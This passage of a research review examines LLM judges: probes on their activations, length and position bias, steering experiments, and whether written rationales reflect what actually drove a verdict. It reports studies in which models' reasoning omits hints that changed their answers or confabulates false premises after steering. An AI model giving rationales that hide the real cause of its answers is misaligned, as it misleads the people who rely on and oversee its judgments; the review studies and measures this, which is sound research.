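In four of the models, removing the shared components did no more damage than removing random ones. The exception was Gemma-3-12B, where removing only the three shared heads lowered accuracy from 79% to 63%, while removing three random heads had no effect. These heads thus seem to also help the model answer factual questions. Gemma-3-12B also gave the two answers about the boy and the lake, so the study's main example of format inconsistency comes from the model in which judging is least separate from other abilities.

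The random control may make the shared components look more specialized than they are. The random components could come from any layer, and zeroing an early MLP can disrupt everything after it. For Qwen2.5-14B, the control's standard deviation was 31 points across the three trials, so the damage depended heavily on which components the researchers drew. A fairer control would draw from the same layers as the shared components, as Huang did for one of the controls on GPT-2.

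The evidence that judgments collapse comes from a different kind of edit, in which the researchers replaced the values on the shared edges one after another with values from the corrupted prompt, whose correct rating is the opposite. This replacement would push the rating the wrong way even if the edges only passed on a judgment made elsewhere. Zeroing the same components during both judging and knowledge tests would allow a direct comparison.

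### Moving a judgment from one format to another

A more direct test is to transfer the judgment between formats. Feldhus and colleagues recorded the shared components' activations on a prompt that the model rated highly, then copied them into a category-label prompt that would normally produce a negative answer. If those components carry a judgment in a form usable in any format, the answer should become positive.

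This worked well in Qwen2.5-7B, where at least 99% of answers changed on four of the five tasks and 66% changed on Yelp. In the other four models, more than half of the answers changed in only 2 of 19 combinations of model and task. In Gemma-3-27B, for instance, 97% of answers changed on sentence similarity, but 5% changed on RewardBench and none changed on grammar.

The researchers attribute the failures to the format-specific components, which they think accept the transferred activations only in some cases. They acknowledge that the shared components' activations may instead depend on the format. One of their steering experiments supports this alternative. A direction computed from grammar ratings worked across tasks, raising Qwen2.5-7B's average rating for sentence consistency from 2.75 to 4.94. But a direction computed from yes/no questions about similarity lowered the same model's similarity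 ratings from 2.86 to 2.08. Of the five models, only Llama-3.1-8B's ratings clearly increased, from 3.04 to 3.47.

If both formats relied on the same internal signal, adding that signal should raise ratings whichever prompt it came from. There is thus good evidence that the two formats share many components, but much weaker evidence that those components encode a single judgment independent of the format.

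### How much a single rating leaves out

Some of the information lost in the final output is easy to recover from the probabilities of each rating, without reading activations. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another answer a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 3. The most likely rating is 4 for both, but the expected ratings are 4.4 and 3.9, which preserve the judge's preference for the first answer.

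In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) found that such ties are common. They had 12 judges individually score answers from 5,000 pairs in which GPT-4 had preferred one answer. On a 5-point scale, Llama-3 70B gave the preferred answer a higher score in 50.1% of pairs and an equal or higher score in 92.6%, so it tied on more than 40%. Ratings also varied between runs. Even the most consistent judges gave their most common rating only 70 to 80% of the time, and some did so about 40% of the time.

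Expected ratings matched or beat ordinary ratings at picking the preferred answer, with average gains of up to 5 percentage points. Probes were most useful when the output probabilities were unreliable. This was the case with Prometheus, a model trained specifically for judging, which did not follow the prompts that the other methods needed.

Feldhus and colleagues' results lead to a similar conclusion. They built an internal score by training one direction in a single attention head to reproduce the model's own ratings, without human labels. Across five models and three datasets, this score correlated better with human labels than the model's most likely rating did in 8 of 15 cases. But the expected rating, which is the average of the possible ratings weighted by their output probabilities, did better than the internal score in 13. So when researchers try to read out what the judge itself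 computed, most of the useful information is already in its output probabilities.

### Wrong verdicts on LLMBar

The gap between output and activations looks much larger in Mukherjee and Sitaram's experiments, in which the probes learned from human labels. They asked whether a judge that gives the wrong verdict still has the information needed for the right one. Their main test was the adversarial part of LLMBar, an instruction-following benchmark. In each pair of answers, one follows the instruction better and the other looks better on the surface, often because it is longer or more polished.

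Fifty open judges agreed with the human label on 48.3% of pairs when they saw each pair in one order, and on 45.6% after averaging over both orders. Averaging usually helps, but here position bias had been hiding a stronger error. A judge that always picks the first answer is right about half the time. If length would mislead it on 60 of 100 pairs without that bias, removing the bias lowers its accuracy toward 40%. On an easier part of LLMBar, the same judges had a median accuracy of 89%, so they could do the task when appearance and quality did not conflict.

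Mukherjee and Sitaram then trained two kinds of probe on human labels. The lens probe uses one number per layer, the preference that a logit lens decodes from that layer, and reached an accuracy of 0.758. The residual-stream probe uses a compressed version of the full activations and reached 0.846.

A rule that always picks the shorter answer, without evaluating either one, scores 0.799 on the same pairs, better than the lens probe. The benchmark's designers paired good answers with worse ones that look better, often because they are longer, so the shorter answer is usually correct. A probe trained on these labels can learn the same shortcut, since length is easy to decode from a judge's activations.

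After a regression removed length and eight other surface features, the residual-stream probe scored 0.686, compared with 0.507 for a probe trained on shuffled labels, and the lens probe scored 0.610. On pairs balanced for length, a probe scored 0.684 and the order-averaged verdict scored 0.482. The two controls work differently but give similar probe scores, which is good evidence that the activations contain information about quality beyond length. The residual-stream probe's controlled score is also the fairer estimate of how much they contain, and it is only a little more than half as far above chance as the uncontrolled score of 0.846.

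### Why the gain follows length

Mukherjee and Sitaram repeated the comparison on seven other benchmarks. The second column of the table shows how accurately a classifier that sees only length predicts the human label, a measure they call the surface-confound score. All figures are average accuracies.

| Benchmark | Length only | Verdict, one order | Verdict, both orders | Lens probe | Residual-stream probe |
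|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.620 | 0.684 | 0.840 | 0.907 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.483 | 0.456 | 0.758 | 0.846 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 0.690 | 0.815 | 0.868 | 0.879 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.626 | 0.697 | 0.739 | 0.756 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.566 | 0.616 | 0.623 | 0.631 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.540 | 0.548 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.564 | 0.608 | 0.622 | 0.647 |
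| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.551 | 0.582 | 0.563 | 0.555 |

The lens probe beats the one-order verdict on all eight benchmarks, and its gain tends to be larger on benchmarks with higher length scores (rank correlation 0.90). The correlation stays between 0.86 and 0.96 when any one benchmark is left out. Length scores from one run also predicted the gains in a second run.

Much of the gain disappears when the probe is compared with the order-averaged verdict, which needs no labels or activations. Against that baseline, the lens probe gains 0.30 on LLMBar and 0.16 on RewardBench 2, but an average of only about 0.015 on the other six. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore recommend using a probe only when the length score is at least about 0.75, and averaging over both orders otherwise.

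They interpret the correlation as a sign that length distorts the judge's output while its activations retain better information. But the correlation would also arise if the probes learned to use length. A probe that decodes length from the activations will be more accurate on benchmarks where length predicts the label well, so both explanations predict a larger gain on benchmarks with a higher length score.

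The controlled results suggest that the balance between the two varies. On LLMBar, the probes remain much more accurate than the verdict after the regression removes the surface features. On RewardBench 2, the nine features alone predict the label with an accuracy of 0.98, and the controlled probe beats shuffled labels by only 0.086. If shuffled labels give about 0.5 there too, the controlled probe scores about 0.59, below the order-averaged verdict's 0.684. This comparison may underrate the probe, because the regression may also have removed real information about quality that correlated with length. Still, the result gives little reason to think the large gain on RewardBench 2 comes from a better evaluation inside the judge. Correlating the length score with the controlled gain on all eight benchmarks would be a better test of Mukherjee and Sitaram's interpretation.

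The probes also transfer poorly. Applying a probe trained on LLMBar directly to RewardBench 2 lowered accuracy by 0.29. A probe that had found the judge's general representation of quality should have transferred better. The drop could occur if, for example, better answers tended to be shorter on one benchmark and longer on the other, which the length score would not show.

### Scoring one answer at a time

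Mukherjee and Sitaram predicted that probes would not help when judges score single answers against a rubric, because a judge with only one answer cannot favor it over another for its length or position. They tested this on two sets of answers in Indian languages, with 80 human scores in each. As predicted, the probes did no better than the judges' own scores.

This is weak support for the prediction, because the judges' own scores were also almost uncorrelated with the human scores. The average correlation with human scores was −0.006 for the judges' output and 0.017 for the probe on one set, and 0.013 and −0.053 on the other. With 80 answers, a single correlation has a standard error of about 0.11. The probes may have failed because the output was already as good as the activations, but there may also have been too little data, or too much noise, for any method to succeed. *The Geometry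 of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) did find some agreement on two Indian-language benchmarks, where judges agreed with humans on subjective rubrics 58 to 66% as much as humans agreed with each other.

Length still matters when a judge sees only one answer. In the seven-judge study of labels, a terser rewrite lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average score by 0.60 points.

Other studies did find gains in single-answer scoring. In *Beyond the Surface*, Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025) introduced LAGER, which combines the logits for the possible scores across layers without fine-tuning the judge. They had noticed that scores from middle and upper layers often matched human scores better than those from the last layer did. LAGER improved on the best alternative by up to 7.5% and matched or beat methods in which the judge reasons before scoring.

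Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-27B score 1,600 news summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They trained probes to predict expert ratings, each from a few dozen sparse autoencoder features. The probes agreed with the experts better than the judges' scores did in seven of eight cases, although the two gains on relevance were small enough to be chance. In the eighth case, consistency for Gemma, the judge's score agreed better than the probe. The largest gain was on fluency, where agreement rose from −0.42 with the judge's scores to 0.56 with the probe for Gemma, and from −0.11 to 0.60 for Qwen, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

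Length does not explain these gains, since surface statistics of the summaries predicted the expert ratings poorly. Fitting the judge's own output to the same expert ratings also closed only part of the gap. One weakness is that summaries of the same article, or by the same summarization system, could appear in both the training and test data. The system that wrote a summary accounts for up to 31% of the variation in expert ratings, so a probe could predict the ratings better by recognizing the system. Haldar and colleagues argue that this would help equally on all four criteria, whereas features selected for one criterion always worked best on that criterion.

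Mukherjee and Sitaram reconcile their result with LAGER by proposing that activations help whenever the output stage introduces errors, whether from length or from poorly calibrated score probabilities. That could be true, but it is hard to test without a measure of output errors that doesn't depend on whether the activations helped. Their narrower length score works for the pairwise benchmarks they studied but doesn't explain the gains on single answers.

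### What the judge could have said

A probe trained on human labels finds whichever combination of the judge's activations best predicts what people prefer. The judge need not compute that combination itself. Suppose that the residual stream at the decision position holds c, how much better A follows the instruction than B, and l, how much longer A is. The judge's margin for A and the probe's score for A are

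judge: c + 2l, and probe: c − l

For a pair with c = 1 and l = −1, A follows the instruction better and B is longer. The judge computes c + 2l = −1 and picks B, while the probe computes c − l = 2 and picks A. Both use the same two numbers, so the judge had the information to pick A and would have done so if its later layers had combined them as the probe does. But the judge never computed c − l, and the probe's weights don't show that the judge picked B because it gave length a weight of 2.

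On LLMBar, there is little evidence that the judges reached the right verdict internally and then output the wrong one. When Mukherjee and Sitaram decoded each layer with the logit lens, which uses no human labels, the decoded preferences were wrong at every depth, and averaging them over all layers gave an accuracy of only 0.461. The lens may miss a preference that middle layers hold in another form, as it did in the experiments on decision depth. Even so, the correct answer emerged only after a probe learned from human labels how to weight the layers. Labels can make even a misleading signal useful. For example, if a judge is right on 35% of pairs, a probe that learns to reverse its verdicts is right on 65%.

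A probe can also differ from the judge because it tracks a different standard, which may have happened with the fluency scores in Haldar and colleagues' study. They told the judges in the rubric that a fluent summary has no formatting problems, but all of the summaries were in lowercase. The judges may have marked them down for this while the experts ignored it. If so, the judges' scores accurately reported their own evaluation, and the probe recovered the experts' standard from information about the text. The researchers describe their evidence as correlational.

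A useful control would train the same probe on activations recorded while the model reads the two answers without being asked to judge them. If that probe did equally well, its success would come from the model's general representation of the text. If it did clearly worse, the request to judge must have produced some of the information. Neither result would show that the judge relied on that information. Mukherjee and Sitaram also found almost no correlation (0.06) between the depth at which patching changes a judge's verdict and how much a probe improved on that judge.

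This distinction matters little to someone who only wants better verdicts. In one comparison, Mukherjee and Sitaram trained the lens probe on 256 human labels for six judges on four benchmarks. Its average accuracy was 0.682, compared with 0.600 for order-averaging and 0.617 for prompting the judge to ignore length and position. They also trained a small model on preferences from LLMBar and tested how often it favored the better answer in 80 new pairs. Its accuracy was 0.463 after training on the judge's verdicts, 0.787 after training on the probe's, and 0.825 after training on human labels. Fine-tuning, where possible, may use the labels better. With the same 256 labels, LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, brought four judges to 0.881 on LLMBar, compared with 0.774 for the probe.

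When checking a judge's rationale, it matters whether a probe was trained to predict human preferences or the judge's verdicts. Suppose a judge picks the longer answer and praises it as more complete, while a probe trained on human preferences scores the other answer higher. The disagreement is a reason to doubt that people would accept the verdict, but it doesn't show whether completeness or length produced it, because the probe wasn't trained to predict the judge's choices.

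## Comparing written reasons with what the activations show

A researcher needs the rationale and the activations from the same verdict to compare them. Most studies of judges have collected only one. Marioriyad et al. and Tapwal et al., for example, collected rationales but no activations. The closest evidence comes from question answering, where researchers have tested whether a model settles on an answer before it writes its reasons.

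### Answers that come before the reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave yes/no questions to five chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to decide whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from a few premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, or whether a sentence about sports was plausible. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the model then wrote its reasoning, followed by its answer.

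The researchers recorded the residual stream at that final colon, before the model had written anything. Using 500 questions per task, they took the mean activation for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and subtracted the mean for those it answered "no". They then scored 500 new questions by how closely their activations pointed in the direction of this difference. They randomly swapped the options "A" and "B" so that a preference for one letter could not help the probe. The table shows the AUROC for each task and the accuracy on logic without and with reasoning.

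| Model | Anachronisms | Social | Sports | Logic | Logic accuracy, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.924 | 0.688 | 62.4% → 62.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.956 | 0.878 | 65.4% → 89.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.808 | 0.707 | 64.2% → 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.903 | 0.690 | 72.4% → 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.961 | 0.778 | 78.4% → 88.6% |

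The probe's AUROC of 0.988 on anachronisms means that it predicted most of Qwen2.5 1.5B's mistakes as well as its correct answers. A probe could do fairly well overall by detecting only the correct answer, because the models usually gave it. But Qwen2.5 1.5B got only 67.2% of the anachronism questions right, so such a probe would have had an AUROC of about 0.67 on them if the model's mistakes fell evenly on both answers.

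Logic had the lowest scores and, on average, the largest gain from reasoning. Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out these answers while they write. The differences between tasks support this, but those between models do not. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from reasoning and still had the most predictable answers on logic, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the least predictable. The smaller model may have answered more randomly, since the researchers sampled its output at temperature 0.7.

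They also tested whether the models needed their reasoning. When they replaced it with an ellipsis and asked for the answer, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they instead substituted reasoning that implied the opposite answer, 52 to 78% of answers on anachronisms changed, compared with 2 to 14% when they removed the reasoning. The models could often reach the same answer without their reasoning, but contrary reasoning could still override it. So even if a probe predicts a judge's verdict before the rationale is written, the rationale may still influence the verdict.

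### Reasons written for a changed answer

To test whether the probe's direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to the residual stream at every token the model wrote. As a control, they added random perpendicular directions of the same size. The probe's direction flipped answers more often than the random ones in every combination. The random directions often flipped close to half the answers, as expected on yes/no questions when an edit is strong enough to make a model guess. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, which the random directions disturbed less.

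In one example, the model judged whether a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi and a basketball free throw was plausible. Without steering, it stated a true fact and correctly called the sentence implausible. With steering toward "yes", it wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and called the sentence plausible. The conclusion follows from the invented premise, so a reader who had never heard of Messi would find nothing wrong with the reasoning. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation.

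In other cases, the premises stayed true but the conclusion did not follow from them. One steered model was asked whether limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand. Its output restated that they were, then called the statement implausible.

Reasoning with both a false premise and a conclusion that did not follow was more common than either of these two patterns. GPT-5-mini classified the reasoning behind the flipped answers, and the researchers drew 200 of its classifications at random to check their consistency. In that sample, 108 cases had both flaws, 47 were confabulations, and 40 had true premises with an unsupported conclusion. Many of the flips may therefore have come from general damage to the model's reasoning. Strong steering made such incoherence more common.

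The edit also covered the answer tokens, so it could have pushed the model toward "yes" while it was answering, without changing any earlier decision. This would explain the limes example. Stopping the edit before the answer would test this explanation, but Cox and colleagues leave that to later work.

The effects were much weaker in GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Its probes scored above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering flipped hardly more answers than the random control. Results from ordinary chat models may therefore be weak evidence about judges that reason at length.

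Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found that reasoning models can decide early whether to call an external tool. A linear probe could sometimes predict this choice before the model had written any reasoning. Steering flipped between 7% and 79% of the choices, depending on the model and benchmark, and the written reasoning often justified the new choice.

### What would have to hold for judges

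None of these models was judging answers. For the result to carry over to judges, a probe at the end of a judge's prompt would have to predict the verdict on new pairs more accurately than a classifier given only the lengths and order of the answers. Steering along the probe's direction, and stopping before the verdict, would have to change the winner more often than control edits do. The rationale would then have to support the new winner.

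How early a judge settles on a verdict probably also depends on how hard the comparison is. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that probes could decode answers to general-knowledge questions from MMLU long before the written reasoning revealed them. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of much harder science questions, the answer emerged only gradually. A judge might likewise settle early on which of two emails is more polite, but not on which of two long proofs contains an error.

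A rationale can be faithful even if the judge favored one answer before writing it. Suppose that answer B contains an arithmetic mistake, and that the judge's activations already favor A at the end of the prompt because of it. If the rationale then cites the mistake, it gives the actual cause of the verdict. A rationale can also be unfaithful when the verdict forms during the writing, because the verdict may be due entirely to an "expert" label that influenced which strengths the judge wrote about. The timing of a verdict is a poor test of faithfulness unless the researcher also knows what produced the early preference.

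Judges also have less need to invent facts than the steered model, which had to make one up about Messi because no true fact supported its answer. Two competing answers usually have real strengths and weaknesses, so a judge can defend either answer by choosing which of these to mention, as GPT-4 did when it praised two different answers about Japanese etiquette. Checking the facts in a rationale would catch the claim about Messi but not this selective reporting.

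### Where in the text to probe

Many experiments on judges read the activation just before the verdict. This makes sense when the judge gives its verdict before its rationale, but if the rationale comes first, that position is too late to observe the decision. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) found this with fact-checking judges.

These judges read a claim with evidence and choose one of four verdicts: supports, refutes, conflicting or insufficient. Xu studied cases in which the evidence conflicted but the judge chose "supports" or "refutes". One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence generally refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models returned "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96.

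To check whether the model had found "conflicting" nearly as likely as the verdict it chose in such cases, Xu looked at gpt-oss-120b's token probabilities when it wrote its verdict. Across 279 responses, the chosen verdict had a median probability of 1.000 and a minimum of 0.99998. In all 57 cases where the model wrongly picked a side, "conflicting" was not among the twenty most likely tokens. The required format put the reasoning before the verdict, so the model had already settled on an answer in its reasoning, and the verdict token only repeated it.

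A judge can show such near-certainty even when it is able to recognize that the evidence conflicts. In a fresh conversation, Xu asked other judges whether the evidence they had judged contained material on both sides. GPT-5.6 Terra said it did in 29 of the 44 cases where it had wrongly picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. Where they had correctly picked a side, they said so in only 8% and 12% of cases, respectively. When they had to list the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict, most of their wrongly one-sided verdicts contradicted items on their own lists. These results don't show that the judges represented the conflict while reaching their original verdicts.

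A probe that predicts the verdict from this position would score almost perfectly by detecting what the judge has just written. Shaik and colleagues applied their flip probe after brief reasoning, so it has a milder form of the same problem.

Examining earlier points in a judge's rationale could show when the verdict settles. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (*Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, 2026) measured the probability of each answer after every step of a model's reasoning. The models usually moved from temporary guesses to a stable answer, often in a single step well before the reasoning ended. Later steps left that answer's probability unchanged, and stopping once the answer was stable shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of performance.

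However, a probe applied during the reasoning may detect only what the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles with several candidate answers. They recorded the activation just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one. They trained two probes of the same design, one to predict the candidate the model would mention next and the other to predict its final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time (chance was 23.4%) and the second 22.1% (chance was 18.6%).

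The probe could read the final answer only as the model got close to stating it. It identified the answer 18.2% of the time sixteen tokens before the conclusion first named it, and 85.7% of the time one token before. Without the second probe, this rise could easily look like the model making its decision.

Han and colleagues found the opposite in Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions. A probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points and a probe for the next option mentioned beat its own by 23, even at positions where the next option was not the final answer. The final answer was also readable before the model had referred to any option. This experiment differed from the puzzle experiment in model, task and type of probe, so it is unclear which difference reversed the result.

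A judge's rationale names "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" throughout, so a probe that seems to detect a preference for A halfway through may instead be predicting that the next sentence is about A. Training a second probe at the same tokens to predict which assistant the next sentence is about would show how much of the signal concerns the verdict.

Editing activations can mislead in a similar way. Han and colleagues replaced the activation just before one candidate's name with the activation from just before another's. This changed the next candidate mentioned in 70% of cases but the final answer in only 0.5%. In a judge, such an edit could change what the rationale discusses without changing the verdict. The cleanest place to probe for an early verdict is the end of the prompt, because the judge has not yet written anything that could reveal the verdict.

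### Hints that the reasoning does not mention

*Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) comes closest to the comparison needed for judges. Three models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one option. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier reply that the researchers had written in the model's name, or a tag that marked the option as correct. The researchers called a response motivated if the model chose the hinted option only when the hint was present, and aligned if it chose that option with or without the hint. They kept only responses whose reasoning did not mention the hint, so in every motivated response the hint influenced the answer without being mentioned.

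The researchers trained nonlinear probes to separate the two groups and compared them with GPT-5-nano, which read the hint, the full reasoning and the answer. A probe applied before the first word of reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano. A probe applied after the last word did much better for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, and slightly better for Llama-3.1-8B. The probes were not trained to predict the verdict. Even at the end of the reasoning, when the answer is settled, activations can contain information about what caused it.

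Only the probes had labeled training examples, as in the seven-judge study's comparison with GPT-4o-mini. The probes may also have used a shortcut, detecting whether the hinted option is correct. A model that usually answers correctly will produce aligned responses when the hint is right and motivated ones when it is wrong, so this alone could separate many of them. Testing only on wrong hints would remove the shortcut.

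Mirtaheri and Belkin also found that probes trained to identify the hinted option varied in accuracy over the course of the reasoning. With an expert hint on MMLU, the accuracy of a probe at layer 20 of Qwen3-8B was 99% at the start, close to chance (25%) in the middle, and 95% at the end. A researcher who looked for a cue only in the middle of a judge's rationale could wrongly conclude that it had no influence. At the end of the reasoning, probes could identify the hint even when the model had not followed it.

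*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) studied explanations that models wrote after answering. Telling three models that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option made them 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose it, but their explanations attributed the answer to the expert in only 0.4 to 6.4% of cases. A model that omits the expert may still be drawing on the expert's opinion as it writes the explanation, or it may be constructing a plausible story from the answer alone.

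Eftekharizadeh looked for internal evidence that the explanations drew on the expert's opinion. In Llama-3.2-3B, a direction in the activations predicted which option the expert had named with an R² of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Editing the activations along this direction changed the probabilities for the start of the explanation more than editing along a random direction did. But editing along a direction fitted the same way to scrambled labels, which contained no information about the expert's choice, reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect.

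Most of the steering experiments on judges used random directions as their main control, and this result would have passed that control. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, did pass the scrambled-label test on one measure, but the real and control edits differed in size. Eftekharizadeh therefore leaves open whether the explanations used the expert's opinion.

### Word attribution and self-written reasons

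Another way to check a rationale is to measure which words in the input affected the verdict. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) does this for judges that label text as harmful or harmless. Its method, CLoVE, first has a separate language model propose reasons for each possible verdict. An attribution method called LIME then hides random sets of words, records how the judge responds, and fits a simple model to estimate each word's influence. Another language model discards any proposed reason that the influential words do not support.

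One judge wrongly labeled the question "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" as harmful. According to LIME, "cut off" pushed the judge toward "harmful", while "fish" and "cooking" pushed it toward "harmless". CLoVE's explanation was that the judge called the question harmful because it mentioned cutting off heads and contained distressing imagery, even though it was a sincere question about cooking.

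The evidence supports the words in this explanation better than the reasons. Showing that "cut off" influenced the verdict does not show that the judge represented anything like "distressing imagery", a reason that the other language model supplied. Gajcin and colleagues also combined many such explanations into general rules. Depending on the dataset, these rules agreed with 71 to 98% of the verdicts of one judge, Granite Guardian, but rules can predict verdicts well without describing how the judge reached them. The study did not test the judges' own rationales, partly because such judges often output only a label.

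*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) directly compares attribution with self-written reasons, though for models that answer questions about a passage. GPT-5-mini saw a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to another about the same passage, with or without an explanation of the first answer. The table gives the percentage-point increase in exactly correct predictions when GPT-5-mini had the explanation.

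| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Reason written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word or short span | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Reasoning written before the answer improved predictions most, but this does not show that it is the most faithful explanation. Llama's reasoning raised the accuracy of predictions about the other two models by an average of 18.2 points, about three quarters as much as it did for Llama itself, so much of its value came from information about the passage. In one example, the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. That is enough to predict that a model will decline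 to say when the Eastern office was founded.

Prediction would be a better test of a judge's rationale if the two cases differed only in a cue, such as the order of the answers. A predictor could read a verdict and its rationale, then guess which answer the judge will prefer after the order changes. A rationale based on an answer's advice on dress code implies that the same answer will win again. If the judge's preference flips, the rationale has made the prediction worse. Word attribution could help with labels, since it can identify the word "expert" as influential. It would help much less with order, because no single word in the prompt represents it.

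### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have examined both a judge's internal bias signal and its written rationale on the same items. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the seven-judge study of labels, read activations from judges that replied with only a number. In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) traced how errors in news summaries lowered the ratings of two specialized judges, Themis and Prometheus, but their prompt made Prometheus give its rating before any explanation.

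The experiment would sort each verdict by whether a cue changed it and whether the rationale named the cue as a reason.

| | Rationale names the cue as a reason | Rationale does not name it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cue changed the verdict** | Open influence: faithful about the cue, even if the verdict is unfair | Hidden influence: a deciding factor is missing |
| **Cue did not change the verdict** | False credit: the rationale cites a factor that made no difference | Faithful silence |

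An "expert" label would be a good first cue to test because a researcher can remove it. The judge would need public weights and would write its rationale before its verdict. Comparing majority verdicts with and without the label, as Brown and colleagues did with expert notes, would give a first estimate of where the label changed the outcome. Gemma-3-27B would be a practical judge because it often named labels on one of Marioriyad and colleagues' datasets and rarely on the other, so the left column would not be empty.

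A keyword search is not enough to decide whether a rationale names the cue, because, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out, a model can repeat a hint while reasoning independently or mention it in order to reject it. The study instead used a language model to find reasoning that credited the hint with influencing the answer. Human labelers agreed with only 36% of the cases that gpt-oss-20b flagged, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. Errors like gpt-oss-20b's would put many cases of hidden influence in the "open" cell, so people should check at least a sample from every cell.

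The experiment should also measure how much of the label's effect is direct and how much passes through the rationale. Let m(c, r) be the judge's margin for the labeled answer, where c is 1 if the label is present and 0 if it is absent, and r is the rationale in the text. Let r₁ be the rationale the judge writes with the label and r₀ the one it writes without it. The label's total effect is then

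m(1, r₁) − m(0, r₀) = [m(1, r₁) − m(0, r₁)] + [m(0, r₁) − m(0, r₀)]

The first bracket is the direct effect, and the second is the effect through the rationale.

Suppose m(0, r₀) = −1 and m(1, r₁) = 2, so the labeled answer loses without its label and wins with it. If m(0, r₁) = 1.5, the rationale accounts for 2.5 points of the 3-point change and is enough to produce the verdict by itself. If m(0, r₁) = −0.8, the label's direct effect is 2.8 points, and the rationale alone would not have changed the verdict. An edit just before the verdict could detect the direct effect, but it would miss most of the label's influence in the first case.

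To find out how the label acts inside the judge, the researcher would remove its direction from the activations while leaving the label in the prompt. Removing it from the start and letting the judge write a new rationale would test both routes together. Removing it only at the verdict, with the original rationale in place, would test the direct route. Eftekharizadeh's results suggest that the controls should include a direction fitted to scrambled labels, and that the researcher should report the actual size of each edit.

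The same design could also test legitimate reasons for a rating. Vasava and Jiang had GPT-4o insert errors, such as a wrong name or number, into summaries and recorded which words had changed. Restoring the original activations at those words recovered part of the original rating, with the strongest effects in the first few layers. A researcher could repeat this experiment with a judge that writes a rationale, and check whether the rationale mentions the error that lowered the rating.

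The most informative comparison is between hidden influence and faithful silence, the two cells in the right-hand column, because the rationales in both leave out the cue. If a label changed 20% of 1,000 verdicts, and the judge named it in 5% of rationales whether or not the label changed the verdict, the column would contain about 190 cases of hidden influence and 760 of faithful silence, enough to estimate an AUROC near 0.8 with a standard error of about 0.02. The internal signal would have to separate the two groups better than a classifier trained on the full text of the prompt and rationale.

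## Internal checks against swap tests

A researcher who doubts a judge's rationale can change the input and see whether the verdict changes, or look for the verdict's cause in the judge's activations. Changing the input is currently the better way to show that a rationale is unfaithful, because it measures how the judge responds to prompts it could really receive. Reading activations is more useful for deciding which verdicts to check and for studying cues that nobody can change without changing something else. Neither method can yet prove that a rationale names every factor behind a verdict.

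### What changing the input establishes

Deleting an "expert" label from the prompt tests whether the judge used it and avoids the difficulties of internal edits. The judge computes its activations normally, no copy of the label remains, and the pair is still an ordinary input. If the verdict reliably changes, the judge relied on the label by some route, even if that route is unknown. The test also works on commercial judges and needs no training data.

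Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that such tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another. A model could produce its answer by one process and its explanation by another, so the two could agree without the explanation describing how the model reached the answer. They consider consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, defend the tests. They argue that if changing an input shifts the model's output probabilities, the model's reasoning depends on that input in that context.

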